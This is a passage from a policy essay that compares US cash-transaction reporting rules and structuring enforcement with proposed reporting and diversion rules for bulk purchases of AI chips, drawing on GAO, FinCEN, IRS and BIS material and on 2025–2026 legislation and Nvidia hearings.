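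Buyers would also have lawful reasons to avoid a report. A start-up might worry that the report would leak and reveal its plans to competitors. If the ban copied section 5324, the start-up would commit a crime by splitting its orders for that reason. Lawmakers could require proof that the buyer knew splitting was illegal, as the Supreme Court did in Ratzlaf's case. The Treasury's abandoned idea of notifying customers would then be useful, since a seller could print the ban on every order form. Every buyer would also learn from the notice that a threshold existed.

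The 2019 limits on seizure would be awkward to apply to GPUs because owning a large number of them is not generally a crime, whereas drug money is illegal before anyone deposits it. If a developer secretly bought thousands of GPUs with lawful money and broke no export rule, the government could prosecute the splitting but would have no grounds to seize the chips. Without such limits, officials might seize GPUs based on order patterns alone, and universities and small companies that buy on a regular budget would be among the easiest buyers to find.

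### How customers respond to a threshold

Prosecutions and seizures involve only people whom investigators noticed. To estimate how many others avoid a threshold, researchers look at the sizes of all transactions. Transactions usually become less common as the amounts rise, and the decline should be smooth. If there are unusually many just below a threshold, people are probably staying under it on purpose. Economists call this bunching, and they often study it in tax records.

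In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) looked for bunching on cryptocurrency exchanges, which publish data on individual trades, while banks keep comparable data private. In 2019, the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, recommended that exchanges check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries, such as Estonia and Japan, adopted a threshold. The United States and Australia required checks on every customer, and a few countries had no rule yet. Nershi could therefore compare exchanges that offered similar services under different rules.

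She collected data on 150 million trades of the two most heavily traded cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin and Ethereum, for ordinary money. The trades took place on 66 exchanges in 12 countries between July 1 and September 3, 2020. Removing thinly traded currency pairs left 22 exchanges. For each group, she sorted trades between $750 and $1,250 into $10 bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the $100 just below the threshold. She then compared the actual number of trades in that $100 range with the number the curve predicted if nobody was avoiding a check. She did the same for trades in euros and, with a threshold of 100,000, in yen.

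On exchanges that started checks at the threshold, she found significant bunching below it in five of six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency, all except Ethereum traded for yen. She found none at 1,000 on exchanges that checked everyone or on those with no rule. Binance US, which had to check all its customers, scored 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coinmetro, an Estonian exchange with a threshold, scored 58.8.

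Nershi describes most of the effects as two to three times the expected number of trades, and the largest, for Bitcoin and yen, as eight times. Her formula points to smaller effects, because it divides the excess trades by the average number expected in a single $10 band, and the range below the threshold contains ten bands. A score of two therefore means about 20% more trades than expected across the range, and a score of eight means about 80% more. Even so, the excess trades over the two months were worth between $8.6 million and $246.8 million for Bitcoin, depending on the currency, and between $3.2 million and $35.4 million for Ethereum.

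A preference for round numbers might produce a similar pattern. Nershi tested this by looking for bunching below 500 and 1,500, where no rule applied. She generally found none on exchanges with a threshold. Some exchanges without a threshold did have bunching below 500, which she attributes to their larger share of small trades.

On July 10, 2020, the British Virgin Islands' regulator told exchanges to check customers who traded $1,000 or more. Nershi compared trading there before and after the rule with trading on unregulated exchanges over the same period. Among Bitcoin trades between $750 and $1,250, the share in the $10 band just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points more than on the unregulated exchanges. For Ethereum, the difference was 3.4 points. If trades were spread evenly, each $10 band would hold 2% of them. She found no significant change just below $500 or $1,500.

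This comparison is weaker than the one between countries. It covers only two regulated exchanges and nine days of data from before the change, too few to show that the two groups had been following the same trend. Nershi also didn't know how quickly the exchanges began their checks. Bitcoin trades were already bunched before July 10, perhaps because customers expected the rule.

Bunching doesn't show why any particular person stayed below a threshold. The data contained no names, so one customer might have split $5,000 into six trades, or six customers might each have decided to trade a little less. Nershi thinks avoidance is the most plausible explanation, and points out that an identity check is free and happens only once. But a customer might dislike handing over documents for private reasons like those the Supreme Court listed in Ratzlaf's case.

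Her results support the prediction that some GPU buyers would keep their orders below a published threshold, but they are less useful for predicting how many. A crypto customer who stays under the threshold avoids showing identity documents, whereas a GPU buyer would still give the seller a name and address and would avoid only the report to the government. Servers usually hold eight GPUs, so if the threshold were 100 GPUs, many honest buyers would order 96, or 12 full servers. Researchers would need order sizes from before the rule to tell those buyers from people avoiding it.

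Nershi suggests checking customers at random, with a higher chance for larger transactions, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. Suppose sellers reported a random 5% of eight-GPU orders. A buyer who placed 20 orders, enough for a training run the size of Covenant-72B's, would have a 64% chance of being reported at least once. A buyer who placed the 2,048 orders needed to match the number of GPUs used to train Llama 3 405B would almost certainly be reported. But a report might show only that somebody had bought eight GPUs, and officials would have to look into the buyer's other orders to learn more.

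### Moving to other channels

A criminal who controls a restaurant can disguise drug cash without splitting it, by adding it to the restaurant's takings and depositing everything together. If the restaurant took in $8,000 from meals and he adds $4,000, the bank files an ordinary-looking CTR for $12,000 in the restaurant's name.

The pandemic made it harder to mix dirty cash with business takings, because many businesses that take cash closed in the spring of 2020. Ruehsen and Murphy (2024), in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?*, predicted that criminals would turn to structuring instead. They examined ten years of monthly data on suspicious activity reports (SARs) about suspected structuring. Banks filed 53% more of these SARs per year in 2021–2023 than in 2014–2019. The rise at banks began around April 2020, as businesses closed, and check cashers and other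 money services businesses also filed more from about June. Casinos' SARs for all types of suspicious activity rose by 29%.

The timing fits their prediction, but the figures count reports of structuring, so they could also have risen because banks became better at finding it or more willing to report it. Ruehsen and Murphy doubt that this could explain the whole increase. Oddly, banks' reports stayed high after restaurants and shops reopened. Ruehsen and Murphy suggest that some cash businesses closed for good and others moved to electronic payments, but they didn't test this against data on the businesses.

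Their study also concerns people who switched to structuring from another method. It doesn't measure how many criminals took up mixing to avoid the risk that the $10,000 threshold created for large deposits, although that risk would make mixing attractive.

A GPU buyer could use a similar method. A cloud company that orders 5,000 GPUs for its ordinary customers could set aside 500 for its own secret project or someone else's. It would not need to split the order or use a straw buyer. The seller would report all 5,000 under the company's real name, and officials would see a normal purchase for a cloud company.

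## Reporting on suspicion, in banks and by chip sellers

A reporting rule based only on amounts misses a customer who deposits $9,000 a day, and it reveals little about one who mixes drug money with a restaurant's takings. In 1992, Congress let the Treasury also require banks to report suspicious transactions, which they now do in suspicious activity reports (SARs). Chip sellers also judge whether their buyers are suspicious, because US export rules penalize them for making sales they know will break the law. Unlike banks, though, they can usually just turn a suspicious buyer away without telling the government.

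### From an alert to a report

Suppose a bakery owner deposits $9,500, $9,800 and $9,600 in cash on three consecutive days. Monitoring software at a large bank would probably produce an alert, while at a small bank a teller might mention the deposits to a manager. An employee then looks through the account's history. The deposits are ordinary if the bakery has deposited about $9,500 a day for years, but if it usually deposits $3,000, the employee has to work out where the rest came from. A teller's note that the owner arrived with $12,000, asked about the reporting limit and took some of the cash back would be much stronger evidence of structuring than the amounts.

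The employee compares these facts with the standard for a SAR, which FinCEN (2025) restated in guidance issued with four other federal regulators. For structuring, the standard is met when the bank has at least a reason to suspect that the customer designed transactions totaling $5,000 or more to avoid a CTR. The $5,000 can build up over several days, unlike the total for a CTR. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can break the rule by overlooking something obvious in its own records.

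The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. It can take another 30 if it has not identified a suspect. It fills in names, dates and amounts, and writes a narrative explaining what happened and why it seems suspicious. For the bakery, a useful narrative would compare the three deposits with the usual takings and describe the conversation with the teller.

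Federal law bars the bank from telling the customer about the report. This gives investigators a chance to watch the account before the customer changes methods. It also means a bakery owner with an innocent explanation may never learn that she needs to give one.

Some customers continue the suspicious activity after the first report. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and many banks came to treat this as a duty to review the customer again each time. The 2025 guidance explains that a bank can rely on its normal monitoring instead. A bank that does follow the 90-day cycle files the first SAR by day 30, watches the account until day 120 and files the second by day 150.

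### The case for having a threshold

Most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed emphasized that criminals know about CTRs and try to avoid them. Many of their officials saw this as an advantage, because avoiding a CTR forces criminals to do things that banks are more likely to notice. Someone with $50,000 in cash could deposit it in one visit, and the bank would file one CTR. To avoid the CTR, he would have to make at least five deposits. Each one gives a teller another chance to become suspicious and adds another similar sum to the account records. If the officials are right, the threshold can be useful even when nobody reads the CTRs.

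GAO found that financial institutions listed more than 900,000 structuring activities on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies accessed structuring SARs through FinCEN's search portal more than 450,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022. Some officials told GAO that a SAR was more likely than a CTR to start an investigation.

Neither figure measures the number of criminals caught, since several reports can concern the same person. The number of accesses can also overstate how many reports were read, because a portal user can download up to 5,000 in one session. At that limit, 90 downloads would account for 450,000 accesses. The count also misses some use of the reports, because it excludes searches that agencies run on copies of the data in their own systems.

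Data on results are scarce. In 2022, GAO found that agencies had difficulty linking Bank Secrecy Act reports to outcomes, and that some were unsure what counted as "using" a report. The reports may have helped with many drug and tax prosecutions as well as structuring cases, but the available figures don't show how many.

The officials' argument also depends on how many people split cash without being noticed, which nobody has measured. An experienced launderer may spread deposits over many banks or use a restaurant's account, while a shopkeeper who has heard that $10,000 triggers paperwork may make a series of conspicuous deposits at one branch. Banks may therefore notice the shopkeeper more often than the launderer, which is consistent with the IRS's seizures of lawfully earned money.

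A reporting threshold does produce leads, though of uncertain quality, but only if someone sees people avoiding it and has to report the avoidance. If sellers had to report bulk GPU purchases but had no duty to report suspicious activity, buyers would have a reason to split their orders and sellers would have no reason to mention it.

### Deposits near $10,000

The October 2025 guidance also addressed banks that file SARs because an amount is close to the threshold. According to FinCEN, one or more transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR unless the bank has some further reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a CTR. The bakery's three deposits would therefore not require a report if the bank knew nothing else about them, but with the teller's note they probably would.

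The guidance left the regulations unchanged and told banks to keep looking for structuring. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* describes it as part of a wider effort to focus banks on reports that law enforcement can use. John Hurley, the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, had called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring.

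Banks had an understandable reason to file too many SARs, since an unnecessary one takes some staff time while a missed one can lead to a penalty. FinCEN had also encouraged banks to document each decision not to file, so in a doubtful case filing could be the easier choice. The new guidance confirms that banks don't have to document these decisions, and that a short statement will usually do if they choose to. This should reduce paperwork, but it may leave examiners with less evidence about why a bank didn't act on an alert.

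Hurley's complaint and the investigators' praise for structuring SARs could both be right if a small share of the reports is valuable and most of the rest concern law-abiding businesses such as bakeries. GAO's counts end in 2023, so they can't show whether banks filed fewer reports after the guidance.

The same problem would arise with GPUs. If the threshold were 100, an order for 96 may just be for 12 full servers, so a seller would need more than the number to be suspicious. An email asking how to stay below 100 would be a good reason for suspicion, and so would three new companies each ordering 96 GPUs for delivery to the same warehouse.

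### Warning signs for AI chips

Chip sellers already have an official list of warning signs, though its purpose is to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2025, BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued guidance on diversion, which means sending chips to a user or place that the rules don't allow. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the guidance contains a list of warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and a list of checks that exporters should make.

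Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists four of the warning signs. The first is a customer who bought no advanced computing chips before October 2022. Such a customer may be a front company set up after the restrictions began, but the description also fits every AI company founded since then, including the many that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Another warning sign is a customer that is vague about its location or its ultimate parent company, especially if it is in Macau or China. A seller will learn this only by asking. BIS also warns about recipients with no apparent legitimate need for large-scale computing. This is easy to judge when a dental practice orders 64 GPUs, but much harder when the buyer is a new cloud company, whose business is renting out GPUs. The last of the four is an address similar to one on a government list of restricted parties. Software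 can check for this in seconds, although a smuggler can avoid it by renting a different office.

All four concern the buyer's identity or needs, and none covers orders just below some number or several buyers who share a delivery address. A US developer that secretly gathered GPUs for use within the country might match none of them, because it could have a long purchasing history, a known owner and an obvious use for the chips. BIS doesn't appear to have revised the list in 2026.

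Law firms differed on how much the guidance demanded. Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS was urging exporters to act, but Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* said that anyone dealing in advanced chips must make more thorough checks, because violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties. The difference matters most to a small reseller, which may have no compliance staff and would make these checks only if it thought the law required them.

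### Turning a buyer away without reporting him

US export rules forbid a company to go ahead with a sale when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard read the May 2025 documents as preparation for more enforcement under this standard. If a seller notices a warning sign and ships the chips without clearing it up, BIS can use the sign as evidence that the seller knew.

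A chip seller has to question a suspicious buyer and refuse the order if the answers are bad enough. It can tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what happened, but the export rules don't appear to contain a general duty to report suspicious buyers. A refusal therefore alerts the buyer, who can take a better story to another seller, while the government may not find out. When a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), by contrast, it often accepts the deposit anyway, so the government learns of the suspicion without the customer knowing.

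The Chip Security Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would partly close this gap. The version introduced in May 2025 would require anyone licensed to export a covered chip to report promptly to the head of BIS if they receive credible information that the chip is somewhere other than the approved location. A draft on the House Rules Committee's website adds two grounds for a report, diversion to an unapproved user and tampering with the chip, and gives the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days to impose the duty.

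The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that version directs the Commerce Department to make reports of potential diversion mandatory. In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The reporting duty was not yet law on December 3, when the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

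The reporting duty in the 2025 texts is narrower than a bank's. "Credible information" that a chip has been diverted is probably harder to get than a "reason to suspect" a customer. The duty also applies only to licensed exports, because the seller has to compare the chip's location and user with those in a license application. A sale to a buyer in Texas normally involves no such application. Federal investigators allege that a Houston shell company bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo for a smuggling scheme that began in October 2024, according to The Wire China. Even if Lenovo had become suspicious, the 2025 wording would apparently not have required it to report a sale within the United States.

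The bill would also require a way to check where exported chips are. This would help with a weakness in the reporting duty, since a seller that never checks on its chips is unlikely to receive credible information about them. But the March 2026 text lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who knows when auditors will arrive can move the chips beforehand. She would prefer random or very short-notice visits.

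None of these grounds for reporting depends on quantity. A buyer with 20,000 properly licensed GPUs in the approved building would not trigger a report, but a single missing server could. The bill would therefore do little to flag someone lawfully accumulating GPUs within one country.

### One order or years of transactions

Even if GPU sellers had a full duty to report suspicion, they would know less about their customers than banks do. The bank knows the bakery's usual takings, its rent and wages, and what happened after earlier unusual deposits, so it can notice when the bakery's behavior changes. A retailer that receives an order for 16 GPUs from a new customer can't tell whether that is a lot for that customer.

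The seller can learn more by asking, but it often has to rely on what the buyer says. A company might say it is opening a small cloud service and provide a website and a lease for server space. Both a real start-up and a careful smuggler could supply these. A bank could check the same story against six months of customer payments.

Other companies in the supply chain see more than the retailer. A server builder may deal with the same data center for years, install its machines and replace failed parts. It might notice that a customer with 500 GPUs on record is asking for help with 5,000. A duty to report suspicion would therefore work better for large, repeated purchases that are already hard to hide than for purchases split into small, scattered orders.

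Sellers might do better than banks in one respect, because an experienced supplier knows what a working cluster needs. If someone orders hundreds of GPUs but has no plan for power, cooling or networking, the supplier may reasonably wonder where the chips are going. A bank handling the payment would be much less likely to notice the missing plans.

### Reasons for a seller not to ask

A rule that punishes a seller for what it knows can discourage it from asking questions. Suppose a reseller would make $150,000 on an order and would pay $3 million if BIS later proved a violation. Suppose the buyer is a smuggler, and a few questions would reveal it. If the reseller asks, it has to refuse the order and loses the profit. If it doesn't ask, it comes out ahead on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 5%. An honest reseller faces a milder version of this choice, because thorough checks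 cost money and may send good customers to a competitor who asks less.

BIS has tried to remove this advantage. A March 2026 letter from senators to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes BIS's guidance that "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid bad information, doesn't protect a company from liability. BIS would treat it as "an aggravating factor in an enforcement proceeding". The guidance should deter a seller who tells staff to stop asking questions. It is less useful against one who merely neglected to ask, because BIS would have to show that the ignorance was deliberate, or that the warning signs were plain enough to count as knowledge.

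Banking regulators have an easier task, because a bank must run a program that can detect suspicious activity. Regulators can penalize a bank for a weak program, as the Treasury did with TD Bank, without proving that the bank knew about a particular criminal.

Penalties of that kind would give GPU sellers a reason to look for suspicious purchases, but they would also encourage the excessive reporting that the October 2025 guidance tried to reduce. A seller afraid of missing a front company might report every customer founded after 2022. Regulators would have to say what they expect sellers to check and which facts are not suspicious by themselves.

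### Nvidia's customer checks

In 2026, journalists and members of Congress raised these questions about Nvidia, which designs most of the restricted chips. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the company about the diversion of its products and requested answers by June 18. She argued that it was unclear whether reports and indictments had led the board to examine or change the company's customer checks. In October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in those checks.

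CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) then identified at least two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. Some US companies of this kind had gone on to lease or sell advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's summary of the investigation, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese ownership is the sort of fact BIS wants sellers to look for when it warns about customers who are evasive about their parent companies, though such ownership doesn't by itself make a sale in California illegal.

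Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered House lawmakers' questions for more than 11 hours that December and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer.

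In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added that Nvidia was still investigating and had a global team that evaluated sales and looked for warning signs. The company had also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee to oversee export controls, and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone, and offered to share information with the government.

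This defense is about what Nvidia believed. A bank that made the same defense would still have to explain why it had no reason to suspect the customer. Export law also covers more than belief, because it counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so what Nvidia had been told matters a great deal. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what Nvidia was told.

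Better information from sellers would help only if the government acted on it. Insiders alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations of Nvidia chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. Under the Chip Security Act, sellers would send their reports to the Commerce Department. Banks send theirs to FinCEN, and hundreds of law enforcement agencies can search its database directly, so other agencies can still see a report if one fails to act on it.

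## How much the cash reports are used and what they cost

Financial institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs (about 59,000 a day) and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Law enforcement agencies open only a small fraction of the CTRs, although nearly all the agencies with access to FinCEN's database call them important.

### How many reports agencies open

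For its 2024 review, GAO analyzed logs showing which CTRs agencies had opened and surveyed all 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database. Of these, 197 (60%) replied.

Agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 9 million of the 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or 5.4%. By the end of 2023 they had opened only 7.6% of the reports from 2014, which had had the most time to become useful. Some agencies work from copies on their own systems, so GAO also combined the logs from those systems with the portal's for 2023. The combined logs showed that agencies opened about 4 million of the 167 million reports that year, less than 3%.

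In the survey, by contrast, an estimated 96% of agencies had used CTRs in the three years to January 2024, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions.

Both results can be true because one is a share of reports and the other is a share of agencies. An agency that found a single helpful CTR in three years could truthfully say it had used them. The share of agencies also doesn't depend much on which ones replied. If none of the agencies that didn't reply had ever used a CTR, about 58% of the 327 would still have used one.

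FinCEN runs its own user survey, which is weaker evidence. In the 2025 edition, 91% of users who search the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but FinCEN warned that low response rates might make the results less useful. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2% to 10% of the people FinCEN contacted for its 2018–2022 surveys replied.

The access logs both overcount and undercount use. The IRS's system records a CTR as opened whenever an investigator loads a page that includes it, even if he was looking at something else. But the portal shows some details in its search results, so an investigator can read them without opening the report. If he downloads a CTR and sends it to five colleagues, the log counts one access. Officials at two agencies that use CTRs heavily told GAO that investigators would normally open a relevant report. The true figure would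 have to be about nine times the portal's for agencies to have used even half of the CTRs.

### Looking up a known suspect

Investigators mostly use CTRs as an archive. A detective who suspects a contractor of fraud can search CTRs for the contractor's name, date of birth or identification number. If the search turns up a CTR from a bank the detective didn't know about, the detective can seek that bank's account records. About 75% of agencies considered this kind of account information very important. An estimated 91% at least occasionally used CTRs to find leads in existing investigations, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every case.

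When a bank files a CTR, nobody knows whether an investigator will ever search for that customer. Most reports concern people who never become suspects, so an archive of reports can be useful even if most of them are never read.

In 2023, agencies opened 52% of the CTRs that listed more than 50 people or businesses, but only 2.3% of those that listed one to five. GAO cautioned that the longer reports are not necessarily more useful. They contain more names for a search to match, and some officials complained that many of the matches were false.

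Investigators rarely open a case because of a CTR alone. About two-thirds of agencies said they at least occasionally used CTRs to identify the need for a new investigation, but few track how often this happens. The IRS's criminal investigation division does, and it traced an average of about 35 cases a year to CTRs in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Financial institutions were then filing around 20 million CTRs a year, so the division opened roughly one case for every 600,000 reports. That ratio leaves out cases opened by other agencies, whose total is unknown.

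Agencies could also get much of the information from SARs. GAO estimated that 64% could have worked about as efficiently with SARs if CTRs had been unavailable, and another 26% could have used SARs less efficiently. The agencies were guessing about a situation they had never faced. Some SARs would also not exist without CTRs, because they report attempts to avoid a CTR.

### Investigations with a related report

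The reports seem far more productive in the IRS's figures. According to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 88.6% of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report on the main subject, and 66.8% had a CTR. Cases with such reports had a 98% conviction rate in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. The FBI similarly counts links between reports and investigations. According to FinCEN, 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's drug and organized crime task-force program had a linked SAR or CTR, as did 15.1% in its international terrorism program.

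A link doesn't mean the report caused the investigation. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $12,000 in cash every weekday, so her bank files about 250 CTRs a year. A former employee then tells the IRS that the owner keeps two sets of books. The IRS opens an investigation, searches for the owner's name and finds the CTRs. This case would count toward the 66.8% even if nobody had looked at her CTRs before the tip. The IRS searched for reports in 94% of its cases, so it would find most of the links that existed.

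Tax investigators also tend to examine people who run businesses, and many businesses handle a lot of cash. To estimate what the reports contribute, the IRS would need to know how many similar business owners it never investigated also had CTRs. It would also need to compare the conviction rate with the rate in cases that had no reports.

The IRS's records of how its investigations begin are better evidence on this point. Only 11.7% of the investigations it opened in 2025 originated from a Bank Secrecy Act report. SARs accounted for 89.3% of that group and CTRs for 9.2%, so about 1.1% of all the investigations began with a CTR. In announcing the figures, the IRS (2026) quoted its criminal investigation chief, Guy Ficco, as saying that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". That may be true of SARs, but it seems inconsistent with the figure for CTRs.

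The IRS makes a stronger case for CTRs as evidence. A CTR can identify the employee who brought in the cash, whom the bank's ordinary records may not name. It can also help prove that a suspect knew about the reporting rule before he began to split deposits. These uses come late in an investigation, so figures on how cases begin don't include them.

### A threshold from 1972

Because of inflation, the $10,000 threshold now covers much smaller transactions than it originally did. In 1972, $10,000 had the same buying power as about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that if the Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, financial institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. A threshold of $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the reports filed in 2023.

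Raising the threshold would remove useful reports along with unused ones, because the size of a transaction is a poor predictor of whether anyone will need the record. In 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of CTRs above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. Most of the CTRs they opened were for $20,000 or less, because there were so many of them. According to the IRS, 46% of the investigations it started in 2025 had a main subject with a CTR below $20,000. Some of those people would still have had CTRs on file under a higher threshold because they also made larger transactions.

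The type of business is a better guide to whether agencies will open a report. They opened 9.8% of recent CTRs from check cashers and other money services businesses, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and other depository institutions. They opened only 1.5% of the CTRs filed over a ten-year period that named a gas station. FinCEN might therefore lose fewer useful reports by exempting more gas stations than by raising the threshold for everyone.

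An estimated 76% of agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help them. The agencies don't pay for the reports, so they have little reason to want fewer. Most of the banks and credit unions GAO interviewed, which bear the cost of filing, wanted a higher threshold.

A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal. The Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, and sent it to the full House in March. A Senate bill would set the same threshold and raise the usual minimum for a SAR from $5,000 to $10,000, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*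 (2025). Two House members also tried to attach the increases to the annual defense bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*.

A law that took effect in January 2021 gave the Treasury a year to review the CTR threshold, but the Treasury still hadn't issued its findings by July 2024. FinCEN then agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused CTRs. The House Financial Services Committee's June 2026 letter described this as a recommendation to adjust the threshold, but GAO had offered that only as one option, alongside wider exemptions. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

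FinCEN has kept the $1,000 threshold in its border targeting order, which requires more reports from areas where it expects cartel money, even as Congress considers requiring fewer reports everywhere else.

### What the reports cost

FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file. GAO used FinCEN's total cost estimate to calculate an average cost of $3.40 per report. Three representatives of banks and credit unions thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable, but others put the cost between $10 and $81 per report. At 21.5 million reports a year, the total would be about $73 million at $3.40 each, or $1.7 billion at $81 each.

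The range is wide partly because banks disagree about what to count. Software can add up deposits and fill in much of the form, but staff still look for missing details and check the result. At one bank, a branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes. When GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which change would reduce their burden most, seven chose replacing CTRs with SARs. The other six preferred sending FinCEN data on every cash transaction, without preparing reports. This option would give the government far more data, but it would spare the banks the work of deciding which transactions to report.

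GPU sellers could probably save effort in the same way. Their invoices already list the buyer, product, quantity and delivery address, so automatically submitting a copy of each large invoice might cost less than filing a separate form.

CTRs account for only part of what banks spend on the Bank Secrecy Act. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that the act's direct costs at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. The costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks but less than 1% at each of the three largest. A similar rule for GPUs might also burden small resellers most, because they would have fewer sales to cover the cost of software and training.

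On average, filing reports of all kinds made up 28% of the 11 banks' compliance costs, and verifying customers' identities another 29%. *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, from his office, says the House bill would cut the compliance burden by 60% to 80%. That seems doubtful, because even abolishing every report would have saved banks like those GAO studied only about 28% of their compliance costs. The claim is more plausible if it refers to the number of CTRs.

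The House committee's letter gives a much larger figure, $59 billion a year across the financial sector. It comes from a Forrester Consulting survey commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. The figure covers financial crime compliance in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a CTR.

Customers also lose some privacy, since they have to give personal details for transactions that are usually lawful. In a 2021 government survey, privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account. CTRs are only one possible source of that concern, so we can't tell from the survey how many people avoid banks because of them.

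### Crying wolf

The committee also complained about "defensive reporting", in which a bank files a report mainly to protect itself from a penalty. The economist Előd Takáts had analyzed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and has some idea of how likely each one is to be money laundering. The government learns only which transactions the bank reported, and it fines the bank if an unreported one turns out to be laundering.

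A large fine can backfire by leading banks to file reports on very weak suspicions. Suppose that filing a report costs a bank $50, the government discovers one in ten laundering cases that the bank fails to report, and the fine is $50,000. Failing to report a real case then costs the bank $5,000 on average, so it should file whenever it thinks the chance of laundering is above 1%. If the government raises the fine to $5 million, that threshold falls to 0.01%.

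Now suppose the bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being laundering and 10,000 that each have a 0.1% chance. With the smaller fine, it reports only the first 100, about 20 of which are laundering. With the larger fine, it reports all 10,100, about 30 of which are laundering. If investigators have time to examine only 100 reports and pick them at random, they find about 20 cases with the smaller fine and usually none with the larger one. The larger fine gets more laundering reported, but the reports no longer show investigators which transactions the bank found most suspicious.

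Takáts therefore proposed that the government reduce the fines, or charge banks a fee for each report so that they would file only when they had a real suspicion. He didn't recommend abolishing fines, because a bank that faced no penalty would have little reason to report anything.

According to FinCEN, banks filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. A 2018 study by a bank lobbying group, which the House committee cites, found that about 4% of SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The increase in filings and the follow-up rate are both consistent with the model, but neither confirms it. Filings may have risen because fraud increased, and the follow-up rate doesn't count cases where an investigator used a SAR without contacting the bank. Investigators also don't pick reports at random. They can read the narratives and search for names, which recovers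 some of the information that is lost in the model.

The model fits SARs better than CTRs, because a bank files a CTR on a cash deposit above $10,000 without having to judge whether it is suspicious. The harm from unnecessary reports also depends on how investigators use them. An official who reads incoming SARs to find new suspects has to read the unnecessary ones too. A detective searching for one person is much less affected by reports on other people, unless they produce false matches.

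### What an archive of GPU purchases could do

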